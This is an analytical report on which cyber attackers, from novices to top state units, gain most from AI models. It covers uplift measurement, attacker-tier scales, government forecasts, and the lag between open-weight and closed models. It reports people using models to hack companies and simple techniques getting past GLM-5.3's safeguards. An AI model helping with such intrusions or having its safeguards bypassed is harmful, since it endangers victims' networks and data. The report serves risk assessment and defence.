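# Which cyber attackers gain most from AI, and who knows enough to judge

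## Attacker tiers, uplift and baselines

Cyber attackers break into computer networks to steal data, extort money or cause damage. They range from amateurs running downloaded tools to government hacking units with hundreds of staff. AI systems, above all the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do a good part of this work by writing code, drafting deceptive emails and finding flaws in software. Governments and AI companies therefore try to estimate how much a given model would add to what attackers can already do, which may differ from one attacker to another. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant gap in knowledge of how the risk is spread across attackers, particularly those below expert level.

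One common argument offers an answer, and draws a conclusion about whom to believe. It makes three claims:

1. The most capable state hackers gain least from AI. Criminal groups and less capable states gain most.
2. Intelligence agencies know the most capable state hackers best. Incident responders, the specialists whom a victim calls in to investigate and contain a break-in, know criminals best.
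3. Whose judgement should count on how dangerous a model is therefore depends on which attackers matter. If criminals gain most, incident responders should carry more weight than intelligence agencies.

In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Jiwon Lim argues that Russia and China have used AI to refine abilities they already had. Lim says mid-tier attackers have the skill to use what a model produces, but previously lacked the staff and money to work at that speed. An unnamed specialist quoted in the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* (undated) says state hackers are generally limited by how much they know about their targets rather than by technical ability, which is a reason to expect AI to help them little.

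The argument matters in practice because AI companies tie their safeguards to particular attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' safety policies, quotes one developer whose threshold for cyber risk is "material uplift" for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. The developer does not specify how much uplift is material, but a company applying the threshold has to know what such a person can do without AI. People who have spent their careers tracking foreign intelligence services may not know that.

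### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. The baseline is what the attacker achieves without the system, in number of attacks, success rate, speed, cost and harm. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to measure uplift in people, a randomised controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with AI, a comparable group attempts it without, and the researchers compare the results.

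In a hypothetical example, a novice working alone and a professional team each try to break into 100 companies in a year. Both use the same AI model.

| | Break-ins without AI | Break-ins with AI | Relative uplift (with ÷ without) | Absolute uplift (with − without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Professional team | 60 | 72 | 1.2 | 12 |

AI increases the novice's break-ins by a larger ratio, but it adds more break-ins for the team. If each of the novice's break-ins costs the victim $10,000 and each of the team's costs $1 million, AI adds $80,000 of harm in the novice's case and $12 million in the team's. So the claim that the best hackers "gain least" can be badly wrong about the damage even when it is right about the ratio.

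The baseline also caps the ratio. The team already gets into 60 companies out of 100, so its relative uplift can never exceed 1.67, however good the model. The novice's could in principle reach 50. But the cap applies only to the success rate. The team might also use AI to attack 300 companies, to finish in a day what used to take a month, or to take on a bank it would otherwise have left alone. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates three effects: a higher chance of success ("efficacy uplift"), a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift"), and the ability to attack bigger and better defended victims ("target uplift"). An estimate that covers only one of them can miss most of what an attacker gains from a model.

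Uplift also depends on what "without AI" means. Murray and colleagues take as their baseline a world in which attackers have no AI, or have AI too weak to solve even the easiest hacking tasks in the study. They estimate this baseline largely from statistics that predate attackers' wide use of AI. The developer with the "moderately skilled actor" threshold instead measures uplift against whatever other research and tools are publicly available. Suppose the novice gets into 2 companies without AI, 8 with a free model and 10 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 5 against no AI and 1.25 against the free model. The first figure measures how far AI has changed the threat, and the second measures how far this release changes it. People who argue about uplift do not always notice that they are using different baselines.

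Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of this kind in biology, cybersecurity and other fields, and shifting baselines were among the recurring complaints. As people build AI into their everyday work, a control group without it resembles fewer real people. Users also differ in how well they use the models, and they improve with practice, so a result from one group in one year may not hold for another group or year. The same researchers point out that "uplift" is a slight misnomer, because some trials find no improvement from AI.

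Finally, a baseline depends on both the attacker and the target. The same ransomware group can have different success rates against small and large firms. Murray and colleagues model the two cases separately to explore whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better defended victims.

### Attack chains, ransomware and zero-days

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from choosing a target to stealing data or causing damage. Golden Gate Institute breaks even a simple email fraud into finding targets, writing the emails, stealing passwords, using the passwords to get into a system, exploiting that access and laundering the proceeds. Many analysts describe attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides an attacker's aims into 14 "tactics", from reconnaissance to impact. An attacker need not use all 14 and may repeat some.

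Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Many attackers also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, a tactic called double extortion. Ransomware attackers often buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who specialise in breaking into networks and selling that access.

A zero-day is a software flaw for which no fix exists when attackers exploit it. Using a zero-day risks "burning" it, because once a victim detects the attack, the software's maker can repair the flaw. For years, a supply of zero-days was a fair sign of a strong attacker, because finding them took scarce experts. That is changing. According to CSIS, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

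### Two scales for grading attackers

Three broad tiers of attacker are enough for most purposes. The lower tier consists of low-skilled criminals, hackers for hire and politically motivated amateurs. The middle tier includes less capable states, firms that sell hacking to states, and organised crime, including the established ransomware groups. The top tier consists of the most capable state hacking units. These tiers follow the three columns in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

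Researchers who need finer categories often use the five "operational capacity" levels, OC1 to OC5, from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues on protecting trained AI models from theft. Each level describes an amount of effort that an operation is roughly comparable to.

| Level | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers start with | Tier |
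|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Lower |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Mostly lower |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Middle |
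| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, state interception of communications | Middle and top |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with experience and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top |

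The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold again to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5, so "one level up" does not mean the same increase each time. The budgets also leave out what an attacker has already paid for. RAND points out that a state with a stock of tools and access can mount one more operation for far less than it cost to build that stock. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the scale, reproducing the 2024 definitions and building a new set of security levels on them.

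The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, published an older scale in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). It ranks attackers mainly by how they obtain the flaws they use. Tier I attackers run malicious code that other people wrote. Tier II attackers can write their own code to exploit publicly known flaws. Tier III and IV attackers discover new flaws. They differ mostly in scale, with Tier IV made up of large, well-organised criminal or state teams. Tier V states create flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states combine hacking with all their other capabilities, including spies, bribery and physical entry, and can run many such operations at once. Tiers I and II correspond roughly to the lower tier used here, III and IV to the middle, and V and VI to the top.

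The Board chose a Cold War example for the very top tier. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM typewriters containing a hidden Soviet device reached the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad, where they transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The United States began looking only after a friendly intelligence service tipped it off, and about 25 engineers then spent months with X-ray equipment finding the device and working out what it did. The Soviets needed novel electronics and also free access to the customs checkpoints, which software skill could not have given them.

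AI makes attackers harder to place on either scale. If a model can find new flaws, an attacker from the Board's Tier II can do what used to define Tiers III and IV. If one person directing AI agents can match ten professionals, an operation with an OC2 budget becomes comparable to OC3. The only workable rule is to sort attackers by what they can do without AI and then estimate what AI adds. Otherwise, a novice who uses a model to match a crime syndicate's abilities gets counted as a syndicate, and the calculation leaves out the uplift.

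### Where the sorting breaks down

RAND grades operations, not the organisations behind them. The names of the levels are only illustrations, and OC3 puts a disgruntled employee in the same class as a world-renowned criminal group. Nevo and colleagues sensibly grouped the two because keeping out either one takes a comparable investment in security. The grouping is awkward for uplift, because the employee already has the access that the criminals must work for, and the same model would therefore help the two with quite different things. Murray and colleagues apply the scale to attackers by defining an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most.

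That repair sets the upper limit of an attacker's capability but doesn't describe its routine operations. RAND estimates that the most cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while the whole world sees only a handful at OC5. The Defense Science Board had already observed that the strongest attackers use the simplest method that will work, partly to save their better techniques and partly to hide among lesser attackers. "The top tier gains least" could therefore be true of a unit's billion-dollar operation and false of its routine phishing emails.

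Skill also moves between tiers, usually for money. In 2013 the Defense Science Board found ready-made attack kits on sale for between $40 and $4,000. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, underground markets now offer packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to buyers who could not have made them. Murray and colleagues place access brokers at OC2 and the ransomware groups that may buy from them at OC3, so a single extortion can involve two levels. A state may also hire a criminal group as a proxy and, according to the Defense Science Board, give it capabilities from a higher tier. In all these cases, an attacker who has never used an AI model can still benefit from a supplier's use of one.

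Sorting attackers into tiers is least certain at the top. The specialists RAND consulted agreed much more closely about what attackers at OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts among them added that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An outsider who estimates the top tier's baseline from published cases will probably set it too low, and so overstate what AI would add.

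Motive does not separate the tiers either. North Korea's hackers work for a government but steal for money, and CSIS estimates that they took about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Lim places them in the middle of the range, with the ransomware gang Akira. Intelligence agencies target them, but they are also the kind of thief that companies call in incident responders to investigate, so there is no clean split between what agencies know and what responders know.

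## Why AI might help some attackers more than others

Each tier of attacker could plausibly gain the most from AI. Low-skilled attackers lack technical knowledge, which a model can supply. Established criminal groups have the knowledge but too few people to use it on many victims at once. The best state units have more knowledge and more people, and their private data and money could give them better AI tools than anyone else has. These hypotheses differ on what holds attackers back and on how much checking a model's work needs. The amount of checking needed has been changing quickly.

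### What each tier is short of

AI can help less skilled attackers carry out serious break-ins. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Security researchers at OALABS obtained his working files and found that he often typed vague instructions and left the model to look for weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. He seems to have lacked most of the skills the break-ins required.

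Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied what criminals write about AI in more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that beginners got little out of AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts already let them do what they wanted without much coding skill. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already, and they mainly saved time on routine programming. Newcomers also valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and they did not want that company from a chatbot. The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it reveals little about closed groups and nothing about loners who never post.

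Beginners also can't easily tell when a model is wrong. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, from a research group at the Atlantic Council, describes a June 2023 experiment in which four people, three of whom had never written code, attempted hacking exercises with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped them reach working code faster, but they were poorly equipped to spot its false answers. The experiment is very weak evidence about today's novices because it involved only four people and a 2023 model. Still, the difficulty of spotting errors is a reason to expect AI to help attackers more if they can check its answers.

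That is where the middle tier comes in. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, consider a capable crime group that knows how to run the best models but is short of money and staff time. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.) They use a simple profit model:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

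Suppose a group earns $1 for each user of a vulnerable program. A flaw in a program with 10 million users is worth $10 million, so the group can afford to spend $1 million finding it. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is worth only $10,000. It is easier to find, but not a thousand times easier, and if the work costs $50,000, the group won't look for it. If a model cuts the cost to $1,000, the group makes $9,000 and can move on to thousands of other obscure programs.

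AI can also raise the profit per victim. Criminals usually treat victims alike, encrypting everything and demanding payment, because studying each one takes too long. A model can read the stolen files and pick out what would hurt the victim most. When Carlini and colleagues ran language models over half a million emails from the energy company Enron, the models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, with fewer false alarms. The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) costs about $0.70 per run, and the paper argues that automating extortion on this scale removes the shortage of skilled staff and makes small victims worth attacking. Murray and colleagues' ransomware models also show large increases in successful attacks on small firms, but only a modest increase for large firms.

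But if software can do the work of a ransomware team, a beginner may be able to run it without the team. The middle tier's advantage depends on models saving labour but still needing a competent supervisor. The novices of 2023 struggled to supervise them, whereas Uren's hacker apparently had to do little supervising. As models become more reliable, beginners could therefore come to gain the most, unless something other than skill holds them back.

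The most capable attackers have advantages that better public models do not remove. In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC considered highly capable states the best placed to use AI in advanced operations, because they have money and expertise in both AI and hacking. It also saw a realistic possibility that some of these states hold enough malware to train a model to write code that security filters miss. The states' specialists can direct many AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) and notice when one goes wrong.

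State units are also short of people, since a single OC5 operation takes an effort comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years. AI could relieve that shortage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies who used AI agents to carry out attacks as well as for advice. Golden Gate Institute's specialist thought the main difficulty for states was knowing enough about the target. AI could help with this too, because the work is partly reading, and the NCSC expected AI to help attackers analyse stolen data faster.

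However, errors do more harm to these units. Carlini and colleagues point out that a criminal who loses 10% of attempts to a model's mistakes loses only about 10% of the value. A spy who makes one mistake inside a foreign ministry may lose the whole operation, along with any zero-day it used. A state unit may therefore have to keep more people checking the work, which reduces the labour that AI saves.

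### Do experts have anything left to gain?

People who believe the most capable attackers gain least from AI usually argue that experts can already do almost everything a model can do, so it adds little. Carlini and colleagues say that states attempting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they could need. They had a second reason in May 2025, when models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws.

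The second reason no longer holds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated networks called "cyber ranges". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into its hardest range in every completed run. The models had no human help, and the range's designers had not deliberately planted a way in.

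The first reason holds for an expert's success rate, which has little room to rise, but not for the cost or number of attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave a freely downloadable model the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A good state hacking unit could presumably have done this without AI, but the lower price means it can afford to do the same to more programs.

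Suppose a unit has 20 specialists who each need a month to build an exploit, so together they produce 240 a year. If a model cut each specialist's work to one day of supervision per exploit, the same people could produce about 5,000 in a year of 250 working days, roughly twenty times as many, without becoming any more skilled.

The ceiling argument would be stronger if it were about demand. A state may not want 5,000 exploits, because it has a limited list of ministries, weapons makers and dissidents worth spying on, and somebody has to make sense of what it steals. A criminal can nearly always use another victim who pays. Much of a state unit's gain might therefore be lower costs or greater secrecy, which wouldn't show up in a count of attacks. The length of the list varies by state, and outsiders mostly have to guess it.

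### From uplift to harm

Neither skill nor output is the same as damage. A simple formula connects them:

annual harm from a tier = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues split harm into similar factors. Because the factors multiply, several modest improvements can combine into a large one. The invented figures below show how all three hypotheses can be right at once.

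| | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier without AI | 10,000 | 10 | 1% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Lower tier with AI | 20,000 | 20 | 2% | $10,000 | $80 million |
| Middle tier without AI | 100 | 50 | 20% | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Middle tier with AI | 100 | 100 | 25% | $1 million | $2.5 billion |
| Top tier without AI | 10 | 20 | 50% | $2 million | $200 million |
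| Top tier with AI | 10 | 30 | 60% | $2 million | $360 million |

In the lower tier, AI doubles the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds, so harm rises eightfold. Suppose that each tier also has a 1% chance each year of a severe attack, such as one that disables a national power grid, and that AI makes this attack more harmful but no more likely.

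| | Relative uplift in an ordinary year | Added harm in an ordinary year | Severe case without AI | Severe case with AI | Added harm in the severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier | 8 | $70 million | $50 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| Middle tier | 2.5 | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Top tier | 1.8 | $160 million | $20 billion | $50 billion | $30 billion |

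AI gives the lower tier the largest relative uplift, while the top tier adds the most harm in the severe case. The middle tier adds the most harm in an average year, at $1.55 billion, compared with $460 million for the top tier and about $72 million for the lower tier. These averages weight each tier's added harm in the severe case at 1%.

This ranking is fragile. If AI also raised the chance of the top tier's severe case from 1% to a little over 3%, the top tier would overtake the middle tier in the average year too. Years of data on ordinary ransomware would not show whether that had happened. Anyone who ranks the tiers by average harm therefore relies on a judgement about rare state attacks, even if the subject seems to be crime.

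The formula also overstates how easily attacks can grow, because attackers compete for the same victims. Hughes and colleagues found people in several low-profit schemes, such as spam websites and romance scams, complaining that AI had flooded their markets. Some scammers said they were losing victims to chatbots. Doubling the attempts in such a market won't double the harm, because the chance of success or the takings from each victim will fall.

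### Bottlenecks

The slowest step in an attack limits the pace of the whole attack, so a model that speeds up a phase that already took few resources makes little difference. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore focuses on the phases that take attackers the most resources and whether AI could reduce what they need. Its researchers used records of real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each phase required in past attacks.

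Suppose a ransomware group breaks into 10 companies a month and has enough negotiators and money launderers to handle 15. If a model lets it break into 50, it can still collect from only 15, so its income rises by half instead of fivefold. Hughes and colleagues think much of cybercrime works like this, because administration, customer management and cashing out matter more to a criminal business than code does. Since January 2026 they have seen forum users announce software they finished with AI's help, then complain that they cannot make money from it.

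A bottleneck in cashing out limits attackers' income more than it limits the harm they do. The other 35 companies in the example still had intruders in their networks and must pay to remove them. The group may also use its larger income to hire more launderers. A state that wants secrets or sabotage does not face this bottleneck, because it has no money to launder.

Attackers are also constrained by the need to stay hidden, which matters to spies at least as much as to thieves. Uren's hacker edited his CV on the same compromised server he used to launch his attacks, which gave investigators his full name, location and LinkedIn profile. AI had made him more productive but not more careful. An attacker whom the police can identify that easily may have a short career, which reduces the number of attempts in the harm formula.

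Commentators disagree about how much such limits matter in practice. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. He had argued earlier that little had visibly changed in the month after a very capable hacking model became free to download. By the end of October 2026, after a run of critical software flaws, he largely stood by that view but admitted he was nervous about it. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so AI that helps with many tasks could transform it. The two positions are partly compatible. If AI halves the time for every step, the whole attack takes half as long, but if AI can't speed up a step that takes 40 of the original 100 hours, the attack can never become more than two and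 a half times as fast.

### Access to models

Access to models differs between tiers, although the comparison so far has assumed that each has the same one. Hughes and colleagues say that essentially nobody in the criminal underground could build a leading language model, so criminals have to adapt other people's. A state can pay to build its own. Few countries have developers near the frontier, but a state without one can take a public model and train it further on private data.

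Everyone else chooses between closed and open-weight models. Closed models run on the developer's computers, so the developer can monitor and ban users. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose most of their control once they publish the weights, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies that the developer can't monitor.

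The time between a closed model and an equally capable open-weight one is therefore a rough measure of how long restricted access can hold attackers back. Lee and Barry (2026) estimated this lag for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

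Other estimates are similar. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested an earlier set of open-weight models and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was shorter on narrow tasks than on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer simulated attacks to test with. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in general AI capabilities since January 2026, so open-weight models seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking than they are overall.

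Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that GLM-5.3 gave the public AI that can build complete exploits without human help, about five months after Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison. But even if GLM-5.3's safeguards had done better in the tests, they would be a weak barrier because users can remove them from their own copies.

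The lag affects some attackers more than others. A careless beginner may use a closed model and hope that nobody notices. Uren's hacker did this, and the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies in more than 1,000 sessions. Saxe argues that the records developers keep are a serious deterrent for a careful group, because they could later expose its methods and targets. Such a group gains more from a private model, even a slightly weaker one.

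Cost also matters. Saxe says that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, can run on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. Those would cost many times the whole budget of an OC2 operation, but a crime syndicate at OC3 could afford them. Paying by use is far cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than the other two, but at that price an attacker can afford many failed attempts.

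### How tools spread down

Low-skilled attackers can also buy what more capable groups have built. Hughes and colleagues describe how that trade developed before AI. The makers of hard-to-use tools first sold the tools, then sold help using them, and finally found it more profitable to run everything themselves and charge for the service. Criminals mostly adapted inventions from academics, security companies and governments.

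AI could follow the same route. In 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) calls this "capability packaging" and predicts that few small criminals will become elite hackers, but many will rent services that write phishing emails, adapt known exploits and guide them through a network after a break-in. Saxe expects a black market in access to open-weight models, so buyers would not have to pay for the chips themselves.

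As of mid-2026, Hughes and colleagues had found no market on open forums for AI services that automate running servers or networks of hijacked computers. They thought one would have appeared by then if the tools were working well, though sellers of such services may have moved to private channels. There was more trade on the forums in fake access to Claude, which criminals sold to other criminals.

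If the trade in rented AI tools does grow, it will make the tiers harder to compare. A ransomware group that rents an AI tool to 1,000 beginners adds attackers to the lower tier and takes a share of what they steal. The beginners carry out the attacks, but the group supplies the skill and the model, so taking the tool away from the group would stop all of them.

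## What government agencies and threat analysts have judged

In January 2024 the NCSC, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, rated how much AI would help each tier of attacker at each step of an attack over the next two years. Its ratings do not fit the common argument well, because novices get the highest rating at some steps and the middle tier is never rated clearly above the top tier.

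### The January 2024 ratings

| Step of the attack | Top tier | Middle tier | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, password theft and other social engineering | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Tools such as malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Lateral movement | Minimal | Minimal | None |
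| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The scale's ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift", so "uplift" alone is a higher rating than "moderate uplift". Reconnaissance is research on a target to find ways in. Social engineering is tricking people into giving away access or information. Lateral movement is spreading from the first computer to others on the same network, and exfiltration is copying data out.

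AI helps novices most with deception because, by 2024, chatbots could write convincing messages without the language mistakes that expose many fraudulent emails. The NCSC expected novices to break into more devices and accounts as a result. It expected AI to give them no help with lateral movement, which means spreading from one device to others on the same network, so they would get into more networks without getting much further inside them.

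The NCSC does not define its scale, but the phrase "from low base" suggests that the scale measures uplift relative to each tier's starting point, so the ratings can't show which tier would do the most extra damage. The NCSC also gave no estimate in money or number of attacks.

The top and middle tiers have the same ratings at four of the five steps. They differ on tools because the NCSC thought that some top-tier states might hold enough malware to train a model to get past security filters, and that most other attackers would not.

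The top tier's rating for tools is also a different kind of entry from the rest, because it gives a probability instead of a size. The NCSC takes its probability words from a "yardstick" that British intelligence analysts share. Each phrase stands for a range:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
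| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

So the NCSC gave top states a little less than an even chance of a gain in malware and exploits two grades higher than the middle tier's gain. That makes it hard to conclude that "the best state hackers gain least".

The NCSC assessment sums up the middle tier's prospects as "Most capability uplift in reconnaissance, social engineering and exfiltration". This must mean that most of the middle tier's own gain comes at those steps, not that it gains more there than the other tiers do. The top tier gets the same rating at all three steps, and novices get the same or better.

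The assessment is not entirely consistent either. In the text, the NCSC says it is highly likely that any limited uplift in malware, exploits and lateral movement would go only to attackers who were already capable, but in the table it gives novices moderate uplift in tools. Perhaps the NCSC meant that AI would help novices write simple malware that professionals could write anyway, but it doesn't explain the difference.

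The NCSC assumed in its ratings that there would be no significant breakthrough in AI during the period, and warned that one could have large effects on malware and zero-days. It also saw a realistic possibility that data, money and expertise would matter less over time as better models spread.

### The May 2025 forecast

The second forecast, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. It covers all three tiers but has no table of ratings.

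For advanced operations, however, the NCSC said that only highly capable states with enough money, training data and expertise would be able to use AI's full potential in the near term. It expected most other attackers to use or adapt models that anyone could buy or download.

It expected attackers in the middle tier to act largely as suppliers. Firms that sell hacking would almost certainly build AI into their products. Skilled criminals were highly likely to get around the safeguards on public models and on the commercial penetration testing tools that companies use to test their own defences, and then rent out the resulting tools. Novices would gain from those services, again "from a low base", mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

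The NCSC changed its view more on which kind of AI help would matter most. In 2024 it thought AI would mainly improve deception, while building exploits would still rely on human experts. In 2025 it thought it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI that helps find software flaws and build exploits for them.

The NCSC was almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, which have fixes that many organisations are slow to install. The time between disclosure and attack had already shrunk to days. The agency expected gains in zero-days only for skilled attackers who could adapt a model to the task or build their own. The forecast therefore implies that AI would help a wide range of attackers against badly maintained systems, but a smaller group, mostly states, against well-maintained ones.

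The NCSC applied the same reasoning to victims, judging it almost certain that a "digital divide" would open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that did not. A small firm whose systems have fallen behind could face more danger from an average criminal with AI than a well-defended bank faces from a much more skilled one.

The NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. It added, without using a probability term, that skilled people would need to stay involved. In the same document, it said technical surprise was likely.

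### The warnings of 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued an alert saying that AI would fundamentally transform both cyber attack and defence. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes its central line: "The timeline is not years, it is months". This is a judgement about speed, and it helps little in ranking the tiers.

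An alert from five allied governments amounts to fewer than five separate confirmations, because the allies share intelligence and read the same public sources. For example, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, cites Anthropic for the claim that Claude Mythos Preview can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. An official warning that relies on a developer's account of its own model adds authority to the claim but no new evidence.

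In autumn 2026, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extended the British forecast to 2028. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports two predictions for the same date from the agency's Annual Review, published on 3 November. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in hacking by 2028. It thinks it equally likely that a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water, will involve AI-powered malware by then.

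The NCSC expects both the top tier and ransomware attackers to use AI against important targets. According to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said China was "best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure and highly likely intended to do so. The NCSC had also called the top tier "best placed" in 2024. China would probably rank first without AI too, so being best placed to use AI doesn't show that it improves most because of it. Still, the NCSC has never treated the top tier as the one that matters least.

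The Annual Review also describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which the UK and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. The NCSC said 500,000 people could have lost power if it had succeeded. For a top-tier attacker that already attempts such attacks, even a small rise in the chance of success could matter more than a large rise in ordinary fraud.

But Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, even state-linked attackers often get in through known, unpatched flaws in internet-facing software. AI that makes these flaws easier to exploit therefore helps state-linked attackers with their routine work, as well as helping criminals.

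In the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to make hostile actors faster, more efficient and able to work at a larger scale, but unlikely to change what they want. Criminals can use extra scale more readily than states with a limited list of targets, so this is compatible with a larger rise in visible attacks from the middle tier than from the top, even if the top tier has the better AI.

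The NCSC went further on 1 December 2026 in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, a blog post by Peter Haigh that followed AISI's finding that two OpenAI models could break into its hardest simulated network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC now thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet official security standards. It cautioned that the tests do not prove AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation.

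The NCSC says in the post that it expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, so criminals would no longer need an account that a developer can close. It also thinks defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks. A ransomware group has to stay hidden only until it has copied and encrypted the files, whereas a spy may want to stay in a network for years. A capable model whose attacks are easy to detect is therefore more useful to criminals than to spies, at least against victims who are slow to respond.

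### Which forecasts held

By December 2026 the two-year period of the first forecast was over, and the second had not much longer to run.

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks (almost certain) | January 2024 | Held, by the NCSC's own account |
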